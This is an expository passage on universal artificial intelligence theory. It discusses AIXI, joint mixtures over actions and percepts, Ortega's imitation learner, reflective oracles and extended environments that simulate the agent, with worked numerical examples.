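Other runs tested agents that seek only knowledge. An agent that maximizes information gain, the quantity BayesExp uses, had seen more than 90% of the maze by step 440 of one run and ignored the dispenser on the way. Agents that look for improbable percepts behave the same way when nothing is random. But when a tile emitted random symbols, they stayed to watch it and stopped exploring, because noise is always improbable, even though they can learn nothing from it. A burst of exploration is therefore useful only if the agent can distinguish things it has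 yet to learn from randomness.

These mazes contained no permanent traps, and the agents planned only a few steps ahead. Thompson sampling's poor results don't contradict its theorem, which assumes perfect planning and unlimited time, but they show that the theorem guarantees little about performance in the first few hundred steps.

### What full feedback removes

Full feedback doesn't depend on the agent's guess, so each step tests every hypothesis, including those the agent would never act on. There is no untried action whose results remain unseen, and an agent that predicts accurately with one sequence of guesses would have predicted just as accurately with any other.

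In a passive environment, the guess also has no effect on later objects. A wrong guess loses the agent one reward but leaves it in the same position as a right guess would, so no guess can be a trap, and accurate probabilities are enough for guessing well. A learner that makes at most M mistakes has a lifetime regret of at most M. It is also strongly asymptotically optimal, because the gap is zero after the last mistake.

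These features must hold in the agent's hypotheses as well as in its environment. AIXI with a dogmatic prior fails at predicting bits, even though its guesses do no harm and each reward reveals the true bit. It fails because the prior puts most of its weight on environments that punish an unusual guess forever. The classification learners' hypotheses include no such environments, because they are rules for labelling objects, in which a guess has no effect.

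## Treating the agent's own actions as data

In the standard model, a candidate environment assigns probabilities to percepts but not to actions, which it takes as free inputs. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to someone playing a video game. The player watches the screen and presses buttons, but nothing that happens in the game can rewrite the player's policy.

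As Aslanides objected, a real robot is part of the world it acts on. An engineer can edit its code, and another machine may run a copy of it. The robot's observations then depend partly on facts about its own computation. AIXI's hypotheses describe only how the environment responds to actions, so they can't express these facts. If the world contains a second AIXI, no hypothesis describes that world exactly, because every candidate environment must be lower semicomputable and AIXI is not.

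### One distribution over percepts and actions

The most direct remedy is to treat the whole history x_1 a_1 x_2 a_2 … as one sequence and predict it with Solomonoff's mixture. Each hypothesis ν_i then assigns probabilities to the agent's actions as well as its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter call the agent that plans with this mixture joint AIXI. Researchers had generally assumed it would fail, but nobody had analysed it in detail.

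To compare actions, joint AIXI needs the probability of the next percept after each of them:

ξ(x_{t+1} | history, a_t) = Σ over i of w_i(history, a_t) · ν_i(x_{t+1} | history, a_t),

where the current weights are

w_i(history, a_t) = w_i · ν_i(history, a_t) / ξ(history, a_t).

The planning rule is the same as AIXI's, but the weights are different because ν_i(history, a_t) includes the probabilities that ν_i assigned to the agent's own actions. A hypothesis therefore gains weight by predicting those actions well, and the weights change when the agent considers an action, before any percept arrives.

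Treating the agent's own actions as data makes a difference only if the hypotheses link the agent to its environment. Suppose each hypothesis pairs a policy π with an environment ν and has starting weight 2^(−K(π)) · 2^(−K(ν)). The actions then change only the beliefs about the policy. Wyeth and Hutter show that the resulting percept predictions match those of AIXI's own mixture up to a constant factor.

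Solomonoff's mixture over whole histories makes policy and environment dependent, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that this holds for every choice of universal machine. Suppose an agent's program takes 1,000 bits. Once that program is specified, adding a copy of the agent to the environment takes only a few more bits, while adding an unrelated agent of the same complexity takes about another 1,000. The world with the unrelated agent therefore gets far less weight.

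### What joint AIXI can learn

The usual guarantees for a Bayesian learner require the mixture to dominate the process that generates the data. Joint AIXI chooses its actions by a calculation that no program can carry out, so the full history comes from a process outside its hypothesis class. Wyeth and Hutter therefore consider the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the actions.

In one example environment, the agent has two actions, 0 and 1, and receives no observations. The reward is always the bit the agent has just sent. AIXI's mixture contains this environment, so the probability it assigns to the correct sequence of rewards never falls below a fixed positive number, whatever the actions. The joint mixture has no such lower bound. For some sequence of actions, the probability it assigns to the correct next reward falls short of 1 by at least some fixed amount infinitely often.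 If that amount is 0.1, the probability of the whole sequence of rewards is at most 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000, after a hundred such steps, and it approaches zero as they continue.

This is the earlier result about predicting labels in a sequence, with actions in place of objects and percepts in place of labels. The earlier remedy of rescaling the probabilities at each step also works here. For any sequence of actions, the agent's probability for the correct percept then approaches 1 in any deterministic environment in AIXI's class that keeps producing percepts. It is an open question whether anything similar holds when the environment involves chance, and Wyeth and Hutter think it unlikely.

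The negative result is weaker than it may seem, because no program can generate the harmful sequence of actions and joint AIXI may never produce it. In this environment, a reward-seeking agent should send 1 forever, which is easy to predict. So there is no proof either way about whether joint AIXI behaves well.

### Observed actions and chosen actions

A joint distribution can also mislead an agent in a much simpler way. Suppose that each morning one of two paths to a village floods, with equal probability, and a local guide takes the dry path 90% of the time. A walker who sees the guide go left can apply Bayes' rule:

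P(left is dry | guide goes left) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9.

If the walker goes left without any information, her choice has no connection with the flooding, so the left path is still dry with probability 0.5. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes such a choice as do(left), which gives P(left is dry | do(left)) = 0.5. We calculate this by leaving out the factors 0.9 and 0.1, which describe how the guide chooses.

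Now suppose a program has learned a joint distribution from records of the guide's walks and uses it to choose its own path.

| Event | Probability that left is dry |
|---|---|
| Nobody has moved | 0.5 |
| The program sees the guide go left | 0.9 |
| The program goes left and counts this as evidence | 0.9 |
| The program goes left and treats this as its own choice | 0.5 |

By symmetry, a program that counts its choice as evidence expects a dry walk with probability 0.9 on either path. If a dry walk is worth 1 and asking the guide which path is dry subtracts 0.2, asking is worth 0.8. The program expects 0.9 without asking, so it doesn't ask, and it gets 0.5 on average. A program that treats the action as its own choice expects 0.5 without asking, so it asks.

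Experience can correct the mistake if the program also has a hypothesis under which its choices are unrelated to the flooding. Suppose the odds start at 9 to 1 that it chooses as well as the guide. A wet walk is five times as probable if its choices are unrelated to the flooding, and a dry walk is 1.8 times as probable if it chooses as well as the guide. After three wet walks and three dry ones, the odds are about 2.4 to 1 that its choices are unrelated.

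No percept can correct the agent if its hypotheses differ only in the actions they predict. *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation* (Ortega, 2026) gives the example of two programs, p and q, that agree on how the world responds to every action but give different probabilities to the actions. If p predicts action A with probability 0.9, q predicts it with probability 0.5, and both start with equal weight, the agent chooses A with the average probability, 0.7. If it happens to choose A five times in a row and counts these choices as evidence, the weight of p rises to 0.95, and the agent now chooses A with probability 0.88. It has become more certain and changed its behaviour without learning anything about the world.

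### A learner that imitates

Ortega builds a universal learner that avoids this error. Its hypotheses are programs that generate whole histories, including the actions, but like AIXI, it updates their weights using only the probabilities they assigned to the percepts. The probabilities they assign to actions affect only how the agent acts. It draws a program at random according to the current weights and takes the action that program would generate next. It treats reward as just another observation and doesn't maximize it.

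Wyeth and Hutter also mention a mixture with weights of this kind. They show that it gives every sequence of percepts at least a fixed fraction of the probability that AIXI's mixture gives it, and that the same is true relative to the joint mixture. The mixture they mention therefore can't fail in the environment that repeats the agent's bits.

Because the agent's own actions are not evidence, it has to learn how to act from what others do. In Ortega's setup, a world might show pictures, each followed by a label. A random device called the gate decides whether the world or the agent writes each label, and the agent can't tell in advance which it will be. When the agent writes the label, the right answer is the one the world would have written.

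Without this condition, the agent could learn the wrong behaviour from perfect examples. If a red light came on whenever the agent had to answer, the program "write the correct label, but write 0 when the light is red" would predict every label the world supplies as well as the intended program does. The agent's own answers couldn't rule it out, because they don't count as evidence.

With the gate, Ortega can turn a bound on prediction into a bound on action. Let ρ be the probability that the agent has to write the next label. Before the gate decides, the agent's probabilities for the label are the same in both cases. Its expected logarithmic loss over the labels it writes is therefore ρ/(1 − ρ) times its expected loss over the labels the world writes. By dominance, the second loss is at most ln(1/w_μ), where w_μ is the starting weight of the true program. If each picture has one correct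 label, then

expected number of wrong answers ≤ (ρ/(1 − ρ)) · ln(1/w_μ).

For a weight of 2^(−100) and a fair gate, the limit is about 69 wrong answers over an unlimited number of pictures. If the agent has to write 90% of the labels, the limit is about 624. New pictures can keep appearing forever, so the agent can't stay within the limit just by memorizing old ones.

The bound fails if the gate depends on the hidden label. For example, a teacher who writes the label whenever it is 0 and asks the agent whenever it is 1 shows the agent only 0s. The theorem also guarantees only that the agent does what the world would have done. Ortega does not claim that the agent earns the most reward or that it is safe, and an agent that learns from a careless demonstrator will be careless too. Like AIXI, this learner is an ideal that no computer can run.

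### Agents that predict their own actions

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* instead treats the agent's own actions as evidence. Each hypothesis is a "universe", a joint distribution over the agent's behaviour and everything around it. The main argument for this approach is the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, in which an agent plays one round against an exact copy of itself. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

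If the agent treats its action as evidence about its copy, it expects the copy to make the same move, so cooperating is worth 3 and defecting is worth 1. If it instead assumes that the copy's move doesn't depend on its own choice, the copy cooperates with some fixed probability q. Cooperating is then worth 3q and defecting is worth 4q + 1, so defecting is better for any q.

The evidential method misled the program on the flooded paths because the link between action and dry path held for the guide but not for the program. The link between the twins' moves is real, since the same program produces both. But this doesn't settle which action is rational. Causal decision theory evaluates an action only by its effects, so it still recommends defecting, because the agent's move doesn't cause the copy's. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* adopts the evidential view partly because it allows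 cooperation and partly because today's large predictive models estimate ordinary conditional probabilities.

An agent that predicts its own actions can also allow for damage to itself, but only if it uses those predictions when it plans. Imagine a robot that gets a reward of 1 per step for working and discounts rewards with γ = 0.9. It could get 2 at once by pulling out a beam, but the roof would then crush its processor and it would never work again. AIXI's planning rule assumes the robot can choose the best action at every later step, so it values pulling out the beam at 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11, compared with 10 for continuing to work. Replacing AIXI's mixture with a joint one doesn't remove this error, because the rule still maximizes over later actions.

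The framework also includes a one-step planner, which optimizes only its next action and predicts what it will do after that. With this planner, the robot would predict that it does nothing once the roof has fallen, so it would assign pulling out the beam a value of 2. If the agent's predictions improve, it learns to expect its own future improvements. The idea comes from Self-AIXI, an earlier agent that keeps its beliefs about its own policy separate from its beliefs about the environment.

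### A class that contains the agent

An agent's predictions of itself and its surroundings become accurate if its mixture dominates the true universe, a condition known as a grain of truth. The true universe includes the agent's own policy, which depends on its hypotheses and their weights. Changing the hypotheses can therefore change the universe that the mixture has to dominate.

The same difficulty arises when two players each keep a list of policies the other might follow and plan the best response. If the first player's policy isn't on the second player's list, we can add it. But this changes the second player's beliefs and perhaps its policy, which may no longer be on the first player's list. A solution needs a class of hypotheses that contains the agents that use it. The lower semicomputable universes don't form such a class, for the same reason that AIXI lies outside its own class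 of environments.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* enlarges the class by giving programs access to an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program could. The machines mentioned earlier, which decide whether programs halt, are also oracles, but each can do this only for machines below its own level.

Reflective oracles, which Benja Fallenstein and co-authors introduced in 2015, have no such limit. A program can ask a reflective oracle whether the probability that a given machine outputs 1 is greater than p, even if that machine uses the same oracle. This seems to lead to a paradox. A machine could ask whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 1/2, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the oracle always answers yes, the answer is false because the machine always outputs 0, and if it always answers no, the answer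 is false because the machine always outputs 1.

The oracle avoids the contradiction by answering at random when the probability is exactly p. If it answers yes half the time, the machine outputs 1 half the time, so random answers are allowed. The same solution works for other thresholds. For a threshold of 0.3, the oracle has to answer yes with probability 0.7, so that the machine outputs 1 with probability 0.3.

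A program can find any such probability by repeated halving. Ten questions are enough to locate it to within about 0.001. This lets a program approximate the universal mixture over all machines that use the oracle, so the mixture and the agents that plan with it belong to the enlarged class.

The second solution in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* is a new oracle for the reflective universal inductor (RUI), a universal mixture over machines that can consult the oracle. The oracle answers questions about the mixture's predictions.

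| | Reflective oracle | RUI oracle |
|---|---|---|
| What a program can ask | Is this machine's probability of outputting 1 greater than p? | Is the mixture's probability for this next bit greater than p? |
| Machines that never produce an output | The oracle assigns their missing probability to 0 or 1 arbitrarily | Their missing probability is left out |
| Starting weights | Agents can have different ones | All agents share the same ones |
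| Questions per output bit | No limit | At most a number the machine fixes before it asks |
| Planning | Can be exact, even without a horizon | Approximate, over a limited number of steps |

The arbitrary probabilities in the first column don't prevent the mixture from converging to the truth in a computable universe. However, they aren't based on simplicity, which is supposed to determine a universal prior. The RUI oracle removes these arbitrary probabilities but restricts planning. Its agents can look further ahead and calculate more precisely as they age, so they come closer to exact planning.

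Neither oracle is computable, though some reflective oracles are limit-computable. Wyeth and Hutter consider this a major advantage of reflective AIXI, a version of AIXI that uses such an oracle. They add that reflective AIXI still assumes unlimited computation, so it isn't clear how it would treat the possibility of improving its own program.

A grain of truth doesn't guarantee good actions either. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that an agent that plans a fixed number of steps ahead, and relies on its self-predictions after that, may never reach the policy that is best by its own beliefs. The proof uses a dogmatic prior like those that trap AIXI. The result also applies to Self-AIXI, whose designers had conjectured that only exotic hypothesis classes would cause such a failure.

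### Environments that simulate the agent

*Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2021) changes the environment instead of the agent's hypotheses. An ordinary deterministic environment is a function of the history, μ(history). An extended environment also takes the agent's policy π as input, μ(π, history), so it can run π on histories that haven't happened and base the reward on the result.

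In the "tempting button" environment, the agent enters a new room at each step, and a quarter of the rooms contain a button. In a room with a button, the agent gets a reward of 1 for pushing it and −1 for not pushing it. In an empty room, the agent's action makes no difference. The environment instead simulates what the agent would have done if there had been a button, and gives a reward of −1 if the agent would have pushed it and 1 if not.

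If the agent pushes buttons with probability q, in reality and in the simulation, its average reward is

0.25 · (2q − 1) + 0.75 · (1 − 2q) = 0.5 − q.

The best policy is never to push, which earns 0.5 per room, while always pushing earns −0.5. Alexander and colleagues tested four standard learning programs for 100,000 steps. Q-learning averaged −0.45, and the other three averaged −0.47, −0.50 and −0.24. By the formula, Q-learning pushed the button about 95% of the time.

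An agent that always pushes can predict everything it sees and still not discover that always pushing is a mistake. It gets a reward of 1 for each button it pushes and −1 in every empty room, whatever it does there. An ordinary environment could produce the same percepts, and in that environment pushing would be the best policy. To do better, the agent has to consider that the empty rooms might depend on what it would do elsewhere.

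Extended environments can distinguish between agents that behave identically in every ordinary environment. A policy specifies actions even for histories that its own choices rule out, and an extended environment can simulate the agent on such a history and reward it for the result. For this reason, Alexander and colleagues propose the weighted average of an agent's rewards over all suitable extended environments as a measure of self-reflection. They define it only for computable agents, so it doesn't apply to AIXI.

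### In defence of the original model

Separating the agent from its environment makes the mathematics much simpler. Because no hypothesis predicts the actions, AIXI's mixture dominates every environment in its class for every sequence of actions, which implies the bounds on its prediction errors. The joint mixture loses this property even in an environment that repeats single bits. Wyeth and Hutter conclude that the difficulty of proving anything about joint AIXI justifies Hutter's decision to define a separate mixture for environments.

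The original model can also represent much of what its critics want. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* acknowledges that an ordinary agent can behave exactly like one that plans with a joint mixture, if its single candidate environment gives each percept the same probability as the joint mixture does. But this agent would be certain of its environment, whereas the joint agent is uncertain which universe it lives in. The difference would matter to an agent that explores by sampling its hypotheses.

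The repairs, too, use much of the original theory. Reflective AIXI uses the same planning rule and kind of mixture as AIXI, but over a larger class of environments. An extended environment is an ordinary one with the policy as an extra input. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring make a more radical proposal, which removes the boundary between agent and environment and treats the agent as bits on the environment's tape. Wyeth and Hutter accept that this seems to cover every problem of an agent inside its world, but they doubt that a theory with so few assumptions can lead to useful conclusions about intelligence.
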